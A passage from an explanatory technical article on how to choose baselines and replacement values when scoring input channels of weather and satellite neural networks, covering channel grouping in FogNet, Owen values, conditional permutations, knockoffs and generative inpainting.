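The correctness scores need similar care. Maps that ranked water first did best. In one group, the overlap fell to about 0.3 after 30% of the patches had been replaced, and in another it fell that far after 10%. But the Dice formula covers the whole area of predicted water, including pixels that the test has already overwritten. Replacing water with land therefore lowers the overlap directly, which gives maps that rank water first an advantage. Schlegel and Hänsch also warn that the good results for shuffled pixels may be a coincidence, because shuffling breaks up small areas of water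 and the network may be reacting to the lost outlines. They do not name any replacement as the most faithful in general.

### From patches to whole channels

The flood study masks regions, so its numbers don't apply directly to masking a single channel. Masking a channel replaces the whole map, so patch size and edges no longer matter. Shuffling would also be much more destructive, because it would scatter the water across the entire image instead of disturbing one stretch of shoreline.

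A network will treat a channel full of minimum values as an extreme measurement, just as it does a patch. A dominant class can also bias channel tests. If most days in an archive are dry, a replacement rainfall map from a random day will usually indicate dry weather.

Masking a single channel creates a conflict between channels that the flood study mostly avoids. Schlegel and Hänsch's minimum patches were dark in both VV and VH, as water is. If an analyst set only VH to its minimum, land pixels would keep their bright VV values but get a VH value typical of very dark water. The test would then measure the model's response to a surface that may not exist, and the flood results can't show how large that response would be.

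### Each baseline asks a different question

An earlier climate study, *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), treats differences between maps, which look like errors in the flood study, as answers to different questions. It starts with a linear model, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ compared with an input of zero, but wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) compared with a baseline x̂, so even the simplest model has no single correct attribution.

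They then trained a small network on simulations of 1850 to 2100 from 80 runs of one climate model. The runs had the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but different natural fluctuations. The network took one run's temperature map for a year and estimated the global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. This required it to separate the common warming from fluctuations such as El Niño. Its mean error on test data was 0.068 °C.

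For one run's map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this figure with four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for baseline (°C) | Difference to explain (°C) | Regions that contribute most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 | +15.4 | 55°S to 55°N and part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 | +1.3 | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas and the Southern Ocean |
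| The year 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 | −2.6 | Much of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

The Himalayas matter for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, but they matter little for explaining why the Earth is not at 0 °C, for which the heat of the tropics and subtropics matters most. Both attributions describe the same prediction by the same network. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between the baseline and the input, and a version of SHAP for neural networks. With the same baseline, the two methods gave nearly identical maps, so the differences in the table come from the baselines.

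A baseline chosen to answer a different question should still be a realistic input. A map with 0 °C everywhere never occurred in the training data, and the network probably gives a sensible output for it largely because the task is nearly linear. The average for 1850–1880 is much closer to the data and can be used to answer a useful question.

Mamalakis and colleagues think classification is simpler because the classes already define the comparison. They recommend a single baseline that carries no information about any class. The flood study shows that such a baseline can be hard to find, since a dark patch resembles water and an average background patch resembles land.

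### Choosing and recording a replacement

The replacement should match the comparison the analyst wants to make, except in tests of sensor failure, where the operational software sets the value. To learn why a forecast is wetter than normal for the date, an analyst can use the average humidity for that calendar day. To compare the forecast with a particular dry day, the analyst needs that day's humidity map. Analysts can blur the channel to test the effect of fine detail, or shuffle its pixels to test the effect of spatial arrangement, as long as they describe the score in those terms.

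Running the network with every channel replaced gives the output against which the scores are measured. If a classifier predicts rain with 95% confidence from this input, the replacement is acting as evidence for rain. Sridhar and colleagues describe a broader check that compares how often a classifier chooses each class with and without masking. They measure the shift as

D = Σ pₘ ln(pₘ / p),

where p is a class's share of the predictions for real inputs and pₘ is its share for masked ones. If a network predicts rain on 40% of real days and 10% of masked days, D is 0.23. A shift does not prove that the replacement is biased, because a classifier that has lost information may reasonably choose the most common class more often.

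Repeating the ranking with a replacement that has a different fault also helps. For example, an analyst who first used a calendar-day average could then use a map from the same season in another year. The analyst should report both rankings if the order of the channels changes. An unchanged order makes the result more credible, although both replacements may still conflict with the kept channels. None of the eight simple replacements takes those channels into account, as conditional and learned replacements are meant to do.

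Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist includes the baseline or the distribution it comes from, the number of samples, the random seeds and the known failure modes. Mamalakis and colleagues say that a comparison of methods should use the same baseline throughout. Some methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, normally use a baseline of zero without the user setting it, so they give any input of zero a score of zero.

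For weather channels, the record should also state whether the replacement went in before or after normalisation, which input times it covered and which related channels stayed unchanged. An entry for one channel might look like this:

- **Channel:** air temperature at two metres, at both input times
- **Replacement:** 1991–2020 mean for the same grid cell, calendar day and hour, inserted before normalisation
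- **Unchanged:** dew point, surface pressure and all upper-air channels
- **Score:** rise in the one-day temperature error, averaged over 365 forecasts
- **Known fault:** the dew point exceeds the new temperature in 6% of grid cells

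## Grouping channels that belong together

In the sample record above, the analyst replaced the air temperature and kept the dew point, which put the dew point above the temperature in 6% of grid cells. Taking both maps from the same past day would avoid this because they would then describe the same air, though on a different day from the other channels.

A channel group is a set of channels that an analyst perturbs together. If x_G is the channels in the group and x₋G is the rest, shuffling the group as a block gives samples from p(x_G) × p(x₋G). Each whole block comes from one real sample, so shuffling preserves every relation within the group and can break only those between the group and the other channels.

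Suppose the temperatures at two neighbouring levels have a correlation of 0.95, and a wind channel has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance d² averages 3 for real triples. Shuffling one temperature channel raises the average to 21.8, while shuffling both together raises it only to 4.2. The remaining excess over 3 comes from breaking the temperatures' correlation with the wind.

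Filling a group with long-term averages is less safe than copying a real day, because averages preserve only linear relations. The average air–sea temperature difference still equals the average air temperature minus the average sea temperature. But the sine and cosine that encode the time of year for GraphCast both average zero over a year, so the squares of these averages add up to 0 instead of 1.

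Grouping also removes the disagreement between the four models that matched on all real data. Setting x₁ and x₂ to zero together at the sample (2, 2) lowers every model's output from 2 to 0, including the model with the arbitrary factor of 10. *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect with three equivalent formulas. For inputs of 2 and 4, one formula gives the inputs scores of 0.5 and 0, another gives 0 and 0.5, and the third gives 0.25 each, but all three give the pair a score of 0.5.

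### Dividing credit inside a group

Owen values extend Shapley values to groups. They average only over the orders in which each group's members enter consecutively, rather than over every order of entry.

In the invented rain example, suppose humidity and temperature form a group and pressure stands alone. The forecasts given earlier were 12 mm with all three channels present, 5 mm without humidity, 11 mm without temperature, 9 mm without pressure and 3 mm with temperature alone. Suppose also that the forecast is 2 mm with all three replaced, 7 mm with humidity alone and 4 mm with pressure alone. Four of the six possible orders of the channels keep humidity and temperature together.

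| Order of entry | Gain from humidity (mm) | Gain from temperature (mm) | Gain from pressure (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity, temperature, pressure | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Temperature, humidity, pressure | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Pressure, humidity, temperature | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Pressure, temperature, humidity | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Average (Owen value) | 6.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The ordinary Shapley values, which include the two orders with pressure in the middle, are 6.17, 1.17 and 2.67.

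Humidity and temperature together receive 7.5 mm. That total depends only on runs that keep both channels or replace both. Splitting it into 6.25 mm and 1.25 mm requires runs that combine a real map of one channel with a replaced map of the other, which reintroduces mismatched inputs. The total is therefore more reliable than the split.

Groups can also contain smaller groups. PartitionSHAP, in the SHAP software, calculates Owen values down a tree in which each branch splits a set of inputs in two. Krell and colleagues explain that its running time grows with the square of the number of inputs, instead of exponentially. It also divides the branches with the largest scores first, so a limited number of model runs gives fine detail only where the coarse scores are high. For an image, the tree repeatedly halves the picture by rows and columns. Owen values give groups the right credit only if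 the tree keeps correlated inputs together, which halving a picture doesn't ensure.

### FogNet's five groups

Krell and colleagues' study of FogNet, published in December 2023, is the most detailed test of grouping on weather data. The version they tested forecasts, 24 hours ahead, whether visibility at an airport in Port Aransas, Texas, will be below 6,400 m. Its input is a 32 × 32 × 384 grid, or 393,216 numbers. Most come from the North American Mesoscale Forecast System, a physics-based weather model, and the sea temperatures come from satellite data. FogNet's designers sorted the channels into five groups by their physical role in fog.

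| Group | Channels | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 108 | Wind near the surface and at 12 pressure levels |
| Turbulence and moisture | 96 | Turbulent energy and specific humidity at 12 levels |
| Temperature and humidity profile | 108 | Temperature and relative humidity at 2 m and at 12 levels |
| Surface moisture and vertical motion | 68 | Vertical velocity at 12 levels, surface humidity, the weather model's own visibility forecast |
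| Sea surface | 12 | Sea temperature and its differences from air temperature and dew point |

These sizes, from a diagram by Krell and colleagues, add up to 392 instead of 384, so at least one must be slightly wrong.

The groups are also built into FogNet, which processes each one in a separate branch before combining the results (Kamangir, Krell and colleagues, 2022, *Importance of 3D convolution and physics*). Its filters slide across neighbouring channels as well as across the map, so the order of the channels matters. If an analyst shuffles only one channel, a filter combines it with unshuffled maps of the same variable at other times and heights, whereas shuffling the whole group keeps every map in that branch from the same day, and the conflict with the other groups appears only after the branches merge.

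### Methods, cases and computing time

Krell and colleagues calculated scores for whole groups, for single channels and for small squares within each channel (the 8 × 8 "superpixels" described on their 2024 poster).

| Method | What it measures | Levels | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Loss of skill after shuffling | Groups, channels, squares | 2,229 |
| LossSHAP | Average loss of skill over combinations of present and absent groups | Groups | 2,229 |
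| Retraining | Loss of skill in a new network trained without the group | Groups | 2,229 |
| SHAP | Change in the output | Groups | 2,228 |
| Channel-wise PartitionSHAP | Change in the output | Squares, added up to channels | 293 |

Computing time limited which methods the researchers could use at each level. One complete run of permutation importance on the squares took 80 hours, and they completed three. Training FogNet takes more than two hours, so retraining it once without each of the 393,216 input numbers would take about 90 years. Retraining it without each of the five groups requires only five new networks, although each should be trained several times because training results vary randomly.

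Channel-wise PartitionSHAP, the team's own version of the method, splits the stack of channels before it splits the maps. It halves the stack by position rather than by physical group. If the channels are stacked in the order of the groups above, this separates related channels from the start. The first cut, after channel 192, falls inside the turbulence and moisture group, and the next two, after channels 96 and 288, divide the wind group and the temperature and humidity profile.

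Fog is rare, which makes all the skill scores less certain. The test data contained 67 fog cases. FogNet forecast 37 of them, missed 30, and raised 35 false alarms. One of the team's measures, the Peirce Skill Score, is the share of fog cases forecast correctly minus the share of fog-free cases with a false alarm. FogNet's score on these counts is about 0.54, and one more missed fog case would lower it by 0.015. A difference of a few hundredths between two channels can therefore come from two or three fog cases.

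### How the ranking changed

With permutation importance, the ranking of the groups depended heavily on the size of the pieces.

| Group | Squares | Single channels | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and humidity profile | Almost zero | Low | Substantial |
| Wind; turbulence and moisture | A few channels matter | Low | Substantial |
| Surface moisture and vertical motion | Highest | Highest | Lowest of the five |
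| Sea surface | High | High | Closer to the other groups |

As a group, the temperature and humidity profile supplied about 20% of FogNet's predictive skill, according to the 2024 poster. An equal share among the five groups would also be 20%, so the profile was about as important as the average group. An analyst who looked at the squares alone might conclude that FogNet could do without it.

Vertical velocity at 950 hPa, at an early time step, ranked first both for squares and for single channels. Krell and colleagues also list the top 15 channels at the forecast time for squares and for whole channels, under three skill scores. The temperature and humidity profile accounts for only 4 of these 90 entries. When they shuffled whole channels, the gap between temperature and dew point ranked first under two of the scores, and sea temperature ranked first under the third.

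The methods also disagreed when applied to the same five groups. Permutation importance ranked the surface moisture and vertical motion group last, but according to SHAP, this group pushed the output towards fog more strongly than any other when FogNet forecast fog. This is partly because SHAP measures changes in the output, while permutation importance measures changes in skill. A group that supports both correct forecasts and false alarms can affect the output a lot but add little skill. But LossSHAP also measures skill, and its ranking still differed from that of permutation importance. Retraining gave the groups fairly even scores, perhaps because each new network could learn to use other channels instead.

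Krell and colleagues discuss this disagreement as a concern, but in their conclusion they cite the agreement of permutation importance with LossSHAP and retraining as evidence that permutation importance is accurate. The evidence that the profile matters as a group is much stronger than the evidence for any exact order of the five.

### Which kinds of fog FogNet recognises

The PartitionSHAP maps gave more detail about individual forecasts. The highest-ranked channel at the forecast time was the air temperature minus the surface temperature, and the strongest influence was near the airport. In correct forecasts of advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over cooler water, the maps highlighted a strip just offshore where the air was slightly warmer than the sea. False alarms had a similar pattern.

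FogNet forecast 50 of 84 advection fogs in the combined validation and test data, but only 1 of 11 fogs that involved overnight cooling of the ground. Krell and colleagues suggest that FogNet applies what it learned about advection fog to every type. The low detection rate supports this, but 11 cases is a small sample, and the explanation maps come from a tree that splits related channels.

They also count 20 of 24 maps as evidence that FogNet is trustworthy, because in those maps the channel pushed the output towards FogNet's forecast. This is weak evidence, since a network's most influential channels usually push towards its own forecast, whether or not that forecast is right.

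### A vertical pattern, redundancy or an artefact?

Krell and colleagues conclude that FogNet learned large vertical patterns. Temperature at a single height has little relation to fog, but an inversion, in which temperature rises with height, is critical. Moist air near the ground with dry air above also favours some kinds of fog. If the network recognises the whole profile, changing one small piece may leave the pattern intact. The scores for wind, turbulence and the temperature profile fell steadily from groups to channels to squares, which fits this reading. Kamangir and colleagues also found that filters spanning several channels worked better than filters confined to one.

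A rival explanation is that shuffling one level creates a broken profile that never occurs. In the experiments on correlated features described earlier, however, such inputs usually raised scores. The pieces of the temperature profile scored almost zero, so the broken profiles evidently did little harm to FogNet's skill. The network also performed considerably worse when retrained without the temperature profile, which supports the profile's importance without relying on broken inputs.

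But redundancy could produce the same fall in scores without any vertical pattern. Suppose a network averages n identical channels, and shuffling them all together scores 1. Shuffling one channel raises the squared error in proportion to 1/n², so the n separate scores add up to 1/n. With 108 channels, the group score would be 108 times the sum of the separate scores. FogNet's channels aren't identical and the team measured skill instead of squared error, but the example shows that a large gap between the group score and the separate scores doesn't prove that the network uses a vertical pattern.

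An analyst could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping each column's average temperature and replacing only the departures from that average with those from another day. A sharp drop in skill would mean that FogNet uses the shape of the profile, while little change would favor redundancy as the explanation.

The artefact explanation is more plausible for vertical motion. Krell and colleagues attribute this group's high scores for small pieces to small-scale features. But 48 of its 68 channels are vertical velocity at 12 levels and four time steps, so most of this group is a vertical profile too. Shuffling one level can put rising air between two layers of sinking air. If that contradiction strongly affects FogNet's output, single levels will score highly, and the scores will drop when the whole group is shuffled together.

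The fall from first to last place fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a group can also drop in rank when other groups gain importance. A clearer test would compare shuffling one level of vertical velocity with shuffling all 12. If shuffling one level reduced skill more than shuffling all 12, missing information could hardly be the reason.

Chance also affects the finest-grained scores. The three runs on squares produced maps with little similarity, although each channel's total was fairly stable. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed coarse groups give more accurate scores and couldn't confirm this without known answers, so they later built a benchmark.

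### Links between groups

Even FogNet's five large groups separate some variables that are physically linked. Krell and colleagues point out that an inversion suppresses vertical mixing, which affects surface wind and turbulence. The inversion is in the temperature profile, while wind and turbulence are in other groups. Shuffling the profile as a block can therefore combine a strong inversion with the turbulence of a well-mixed afternoon.

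Other links are tighter. Specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air, is in the turbulence and moisture group, but it follows almost exactly from the temperature, relative humidity and pressure. Suppose the air at 900 hPa is at 15 °C with a relative humidity of 80%, which gives a specific humidity of 9.5 g per kilogram. If the shuffled profile brings in air at 5 °C with a relative humidity of 60%, the specific humidity channel stays at 9.5 g. Air at 5 °C can hold only about 6 g at that pressure, so the unchanged specific humidity implies a relative humidity of about 156%, while the value in the shuffled profile is 60%.

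An exact identity also links two of the groups. The profile group contains the air temperature at 2 m, and the sea-surface group contains the difference between air and sea temperature. Replacing either group alone makes the difference wrong, just as replacing a single channel does. The group scores therefore still rely on some impossible inputs, and only the team's retraining test avoids them completely.

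### Flood maps under cloud

Channel groups suit satellite data because experts usually think in terms of sensors and families of bands. *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (Lee and Li, 2026) used channel groups to test whether flood-mapping networks rely on the right sensor. Radar passes through cloud but visible light doesn't, so a network that correctly finds water under cloud should rely mainly on radar.

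Lee and Li's first test used 900 pairs of radar and optical images from 18 floods. They divided the channels into three groups: the two radar bands, the visible bands (red, green and blue), and near-infrared, which works better than visible light through thin cloud. Their method, Channel-Group SHAP, calculates a Shapley value for each group at every pixel. It replaces an absent group with its expected value, which is correct only if the groups are independent and the network is roughly linear. Lee and Li list both assumptions as limitations, and they compare the groups' rankings instead of their exact scores to reduce the effect of errors.

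Five kinds of network, each trained ten times, had similar accuracy. The average overlap between predicted and labelled water (the shared area divided by the combined area) ranged from 83.6% to 85.7%. The share of correctly identified water pixels for which radar ranked first varied far more, from 54.7% for one kind of network to 90.9% for another. This share also varied widely between training runs of the same design, with standard deviations of 10 to 24 percentage points.

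For pixels with low near-infrared values, Lee and Li expected radar and near-infrared to be the top two groups. All five designs scored above 95% on this test, but it is easier than the one that counts only radar as correct. A random ranking of the three groups would average 58% on this test and 33% on the other.

In some networks, visible light ranked first under thick cloud. Lee and Li suggest that these networks may have learned a shortcut, because thick cloud and floods often occur together. The way the bands were replaced could also explain the ranking. Thick cloud is bright in both visible and near-infrared light, so replacing only the visible bands with average values leaves an image with cloud in near-infrared light but not in visible light. The networks' response to this mismatch can vary between runs even when their flood maps agree. The results can't show whether the networks use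 different evidence on real images or only react differently to the mismatch. Treating all four optical bands as one group would remove the mismatch, but it would also hide the difference between visible and near-infrared light that Lee and Li wanted to measure.

Their second test used radar images from before and after each flood, and grouped the two dates together so that a replacement could not create a false change between them. For floods on open land, the groups used in the rules that labelled the training data ranked highest, with average alignment scores above 99%. For urban floods, the averages ranged from 80% to 93%. But the two radar polarisations remained in separate groups, so a replacement could still combine a flooded surface in one with an average surface in the other.

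### Shifting a whole sounding

Replacing a group with another day's data is a large change, and a smaller one may be enough. *Physical XAI* (SciPy, 2025), a talk abstract from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), proposes moving groups of variables together "relative to their own distributions" to keep the inputs realistic. It also proposes calculating Sobol indices for groups. A Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that comes from one input or group, or from an interaction between several. The usual calculation assumes independent inputs, so correlated groups would cause the same difficulty as in the flood study. The abstract gives no results.

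One of the talk's two examples is a network that predicts rain, snow, freezing rain or ice pellets. *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (Becker, Gagne and colleagues, 2025) describes its input as temperature, dew point and two wind components at 21 heights, 250 m apart. These 84 numbers form a sounding, or vertical profile. Warming a single height by 4 °C makes the temperature fall by an extra 4 °C over the next 250 m. This is an extra 16 °C per kilometre, and air overturns when the temperature drops by more than about 10 °C per kilometre. Warming all 21 heights by 4 °C leaves the temperature differences between them unchanged. The dew points must also rise to keep the relative humidity roughly the same.

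Data preparation can make such shifts easier or harder. Becker and colleagues rescale each variable with one median and one spread for all heights, so adding a constant to the rescaled temperatures warms every height equally. If they had rescaled each height separately, the same constant would have warmed some heights more than others and changed the shape of the profile.

They also built a tool that lets forecasters drag a sounding into a new shape and watch the probabilities change. The tool accepts any profile, so the user has to keep it realistic. It also displays an uncertainty value that should rise when the network has seen few similar soundings. A high value doesn't prove that a profile is impossible, because Becker and colleagues also found high values for real soundings on the border between freezing rain and ice pellets.

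### How large should a group be?

Perturbing larger groups breaks fewer relations but gives less detail. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *The Influence of Feature Aggregation for Explainable AI for High-Dimensional Geoscience Applications*, describe coarse groups as more reliable but less detailed than fine ones. From the score for FogNet's wind group, a forecaster can't tell whether the network uses the surface wind, the change of wind with height or the change over time. Merging all groups that share a physical link would eventually put the whole input into one group, and its score would give no information about individual variables.

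The choice of groups can also change how much credit a variable receives. Suppose a forecast rises by 6 mm when at least one of three redundant channels is present. Each channel has a Shapley value of 2 mm, so two of them together receive 4 mm. If the analyst groups those two, the group and the remaining channel receive 3 mm each, even though the model and the data haven't changed.

Groups can come from physics, as in FogNet, or from statistics. On their 2024 poster, Krell and colleagues propose building nested clusters from either correlations across a large dataset or similar values within one sample. Grouping by correlation can capture links between distant regions that a geometric grid would miss, but it can also miss exact relations. For example, clustering by correlation alone would put the sine and cosine of the date in different groups. An analyst should therefore start with the known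 equations and use correlations to find links the equations leave out.

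## Ways to avoid unrealistic inputs

Perturbing related channels as a group keeps them consistent with each other but doesn't give a separate score for each one. Other methods alter one channel, or the whole state of the atmosphere, and are designed to keep the result close to real weather. The simplest of these requires one regression per channel, and the most computationally demanding requires a new network.

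### Shuffling what the other channels cannot predict

An analyst can repair permutation importance by limiting what it shuffles. They first fit a regression that predicts the channel under test from the channels they keep. They then shuffle only the residuals, which are the differences between the real values and the predictions, and add them back:

x′ⱼ = E[Xⱼ | x₋ⱼ] + a residual from another sample.

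*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) uses this construction, which preserves a variable's dependence on the others and changes only the independent part. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this approach avoids estimating a full conditional distribution. However, the residuals must have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. Gaussian data meet this condition, but many weather channels do not.

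Suppose a regression predicts the dew point from the air temperature. On a humid day at 22 °C it predicts 15 °C, but the real dew point is 20 °C, so the residual is +5 °C. The shuffle moves this residual to a day at 12 °C with a predicted dew point of 9 °C. The new dew point is 14 °C, which is 2 °C above the air temperature.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to restrict permutations. The first converts each feature to normal scores by replacing its values with the matching positions on a bell curve. The analyst shuffles residuals on that scale and converts back, so every new value stays within the feature's observed range. In a test with two features correlated at 0.95, shuffling residuals without the conversion put some points outside that range, while the full procedure kept the points within the cloud of real data. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution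 if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly Gaussian after the conversion. The conversion alone would not prevent the dew-point error, because 14 °C is an ordinary dew point.

The second strategy uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. A knockoff can swap places with its original without changing the joint distribution, and it is built without using the quantity the model predicts. The third strategy divides a feature's range into intervals and moves each real sample only to the two edges of its own interval. This follows accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which show how a model responds to small changes in a feature.

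The team tested all three on the ten-feature simulation described earlier, with a correlation of 0.9 between features 1 and 2.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Residual shuffling on normal scores | Close to the correct values for the linear model and the network, more variable for the forest |
| Knockoffs on normal scores | Much the same |
| Small steps, scored by squared change in output | Far from the correct values, with a wrong ranking |
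| Small steps, scored by squared slope | Features 1 and 2 score like features 3 to 5, as if nothing were correlated |

The squared-change score depends on the width of the intervals. For a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a range from 0 to 1, the score is half the squared interval width, which is 0.005 with ten intervals and 0.00005 with a hundred.

The two better strategies, residual shuffling and knockoffs, can still give different scores. In the Boston housing example, the zoning feature scored 0.72 with residual shuffling and 54 with knockoffs. Both strategies have the same theoretical guarantee, so the gap suggests that the housing data do not have a Gaussian copula.

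These tests used tables with at most 13 features, while FogNet takes 393,216 numbers as input. A daily archive covering 30 years has about 11,000 samples. A regression with more predictors than samples can fit every value perfectly, which leaves no residuals to shuffle and gives every channel a score of zero. For maps, an analyst would have to limit the predictors, for example to the other channels at the same grid point and its neighbours. They should also move whole residual maps between days, because shuffling each cell separately would destroy the spatial pattern.

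### Drawing from the conditional distribution

Conditional sampling draws new values from p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) instead of rearranging old ones. If the channels are jointly Gaussian with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the draw has

mean μⱼ + Σⱼ,₋ⱼ Σ₋ⱼ,₋ⱼ⁻¹ (x₋ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ) and variance Σⱼⱼ − Σⱼ,₋ⱼ Σ₋ⱼ,₋ⱼ⁻¹ Σ₋ⱼ,ⱼ.

*xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that offers conditional Gaussian sampling as a fast option for numeric features, along with several other samplers. In its example, two features have a correlation of 0.8, but only the first affects the outcome. Conditional importance correctly shows that the second adds nothing once the first is known. The Gaussian formula suits temperature better than rainfall, because rainfall is exactly zero on most days in many places.

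More flexible samplers need more data. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) lists knockoffs, imputation and shuffling within the leaves of a decision tree as sampling methods, and warns that conditional sampling is difficult for many continuous variables. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) says it can be hard to access the conditional distribution and to get enough data for stable scores. It also warns that SAGE, a global Shapley method that is conditional in theory, often becomes marginal in practice because users choose the easier sampling.

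An analyst can condition on only some of the channels. The samplers in *xplainfi* accept any set of features to condition on. For example, an analyst could condition a replacement dew point on the air temperature and pressure but not the wind. The replacement would then stay within the saturation limit if the sampler had learned that limit, but it could still conflict with the wind.

### Realistic replacements can hide a channel

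A conditional replacement is realistic because it resembles the value it replaces, but this similarity also weakens the test. In the earlier example, two channels with a correlation of 0.95 both equal 2, so the conditional replacement for channel 2 averages 1.9. If the model uses only channel 2, its output changes by only 0.1 on average, and the channel looks unimportant even though it determines the whole forecast.

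| Model | Change when x₂ becomes 0 | Average change with a conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | −2 | −0.1 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | −1 | −0.05 |
| x₁ + 0.3(x₁ − x₂) | +0.6 | +0.03 |

Every nonzero change shrinks by a factor of 20, whether it reflects a real dependence or, as in the last row, an accident of training. So a conditional replacement cannot separate the two for a linear model. It helps most when a model's output becomes erratic away from the data, as the housing regression's did.

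The trade-off can also reverse a ranking. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional score for features 1 and 2 is 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. Feature 7, with half their coefficient and no correlated partner, has a correct score of about 0.04. Ranking by these scores would put feature 7 above features 1 and 2, although the outcome responds twice as strongly to either of them. A low conditional score means that the remaining channels can replace the information in the one being tested. If two channels can replace each other, both may score near zero even though losing both would make the forecast much worse.

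Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) describe the same problem in images in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*. Crude fills make irrelevant pixels seem important because the altered image looks unlike the training data. Generated fills remove many of these false positives, but they can miss relevant pixels because they reproduce the original too well. The team used three kinds of fill to search for the smallest region that supports a classifier's answer about a handwritten digit. With a blank background, the search marked nearly the whole digit. With a generative model, it marked only a few pixels at the ends and curves of the strokes. With knockoffs, it marked larger regions, including places outside the digit where added ink would turn it into another number.

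Averaged over all digits, knockoffs scored best on a measure that rewards small, informative regions. But they had a consistent advantage only for 0, 3 and 8, and they failed when the knockoff looked like the same digit as the original. The study had no ground truth for which pixels mattered, so it couldn't count missed pixels, and its evidence for false negatives is mostly visual.

Knockoffs help less when channels are strongly correlated. For two Gaussian channels with a correlation of 0.95, the standard construction gives each knockoff a correlation of 0.9 with its original. When both channels equal 2, the knockoff averages 1.9. A replacement that closely matches a near-duplicate channel cannot differ greatly from the original.

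An analyst can show this limit by reporting how well the other channels predict the one being tested. Here, channel 1 explains 90% of the variance of channel 2, so readers can expect channel 2's conditional score to be low regardless of how the model uses it. Replacing both channels together, conditional on all the others, then shows whether the model relies on the information they share.

### Generated faces and missing seals

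*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) replaces the masked patches in LIME using generative models, which can produce whole images instead of single numbers. One version uses a normalising flow, a network that converts an image into Gaussian numbers and can reverse the conversion exactly. This version mixes the numbers with random ones and converts the result back, which gives a different but realistic image. The other version uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes the noise with some randomness, so the result differs from the original.

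Both versions change the entire image, so LIME's on-off record of masked patches no longer works. POMELO instead measures how much each patch changed and fits a linear model relating these changes to the classifier's output.

Ademi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that recognises hair colour in small portraits. They measured how far the altered images were from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance in a network's internal features.

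| Images | Average distance score |
|---|---|
| Normalising flow | 398 |
| Real validation images | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Patches filled with their own average | 423 |
| Blurred patches | 496 |
| Grey patches | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs | 640 |
| Black patches | 717 |

The generated images scored about the same as real ones, while black patches scored worse than photographs of unrelated objects. Black patches also pushed the classifier towards "black hair", just as dark patches resembled water in the flood study. But averaging each patch did almost as well as the generators on this measure. The explanations based on the normalising flow overlapped best with hand-drawn outlines of the hair, although this overlap shows agreement with people rather than with the classifier.

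Generating 1,000 altered images took about 2 seconds with ordinary patches, 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model. The generators also need training data similar to the classifier's.

Because the generator changes correlated features together, the explanation also highlights them together. If every blond person in the data had blue eyes, POMELO would mark both the hair and the eyes, even if the classifier used only one of them. Ademi and colleagues consider this useful for finding misleading patterns in a dataset. In a weather model, neighbouring temperature levels would share credit, much as they do with conditional Shapley values.

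A more targeted approach, inpainting, uses a generative model to redraw one region of an image. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the seals automatically and used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to fill the outlines with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of 44 images. In a separate test, they pasted the original seals onto new backgrounds. This suppressed the detections in only 42 of 660 composites, so the detector relies mainly on the animals rather than the scenery.

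The edits were less reliable when the team tried to replace seals with boats. The generator drew a plausible boat in only 20 of 44 images, and the detector still reported a seal in half of those. The other 24 edits removed the seal without adding a boat, but the published 59% rate of changed predictions includes all 44 attempts. For two similar-looking replacements, the detector reported nothing in one and a detection with 0.45 confidence in the other. Analysts therefore need to inspect the edits before interpreting the scores. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days to generate 50,000 images on one high-end processor, or about nine seconds per image.

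A generator for weather channels would have to learn from all the linked channels together, since one trained on photographs would not have learned how height relates to temperature. Its output would also need numerical checks, because people cannot see whether a height map agrees with 13 temperature maps, although they can easily see when a boat is missing in a photograph.

### Perturbing the whole state of the atmosphere

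An archive of past weather offers a simpler source of consistent changes. If A and B are two real states, an analyst can add a fraction a of their difference to today's state x:

x′ = x + a(B − A), applied to every channel.

Layer thickness is linear in mean virtual temperature, and the balanced wind is linear in the slope of a pressure surface. If all three states satisfy these relations, x′ does too. The air–sea temperature difference also stays correct. Taking A and B from the same date in different years leaves the calendar inputs unchanged. But saturation is not linear, so the analyst must still check humidity and dew point.

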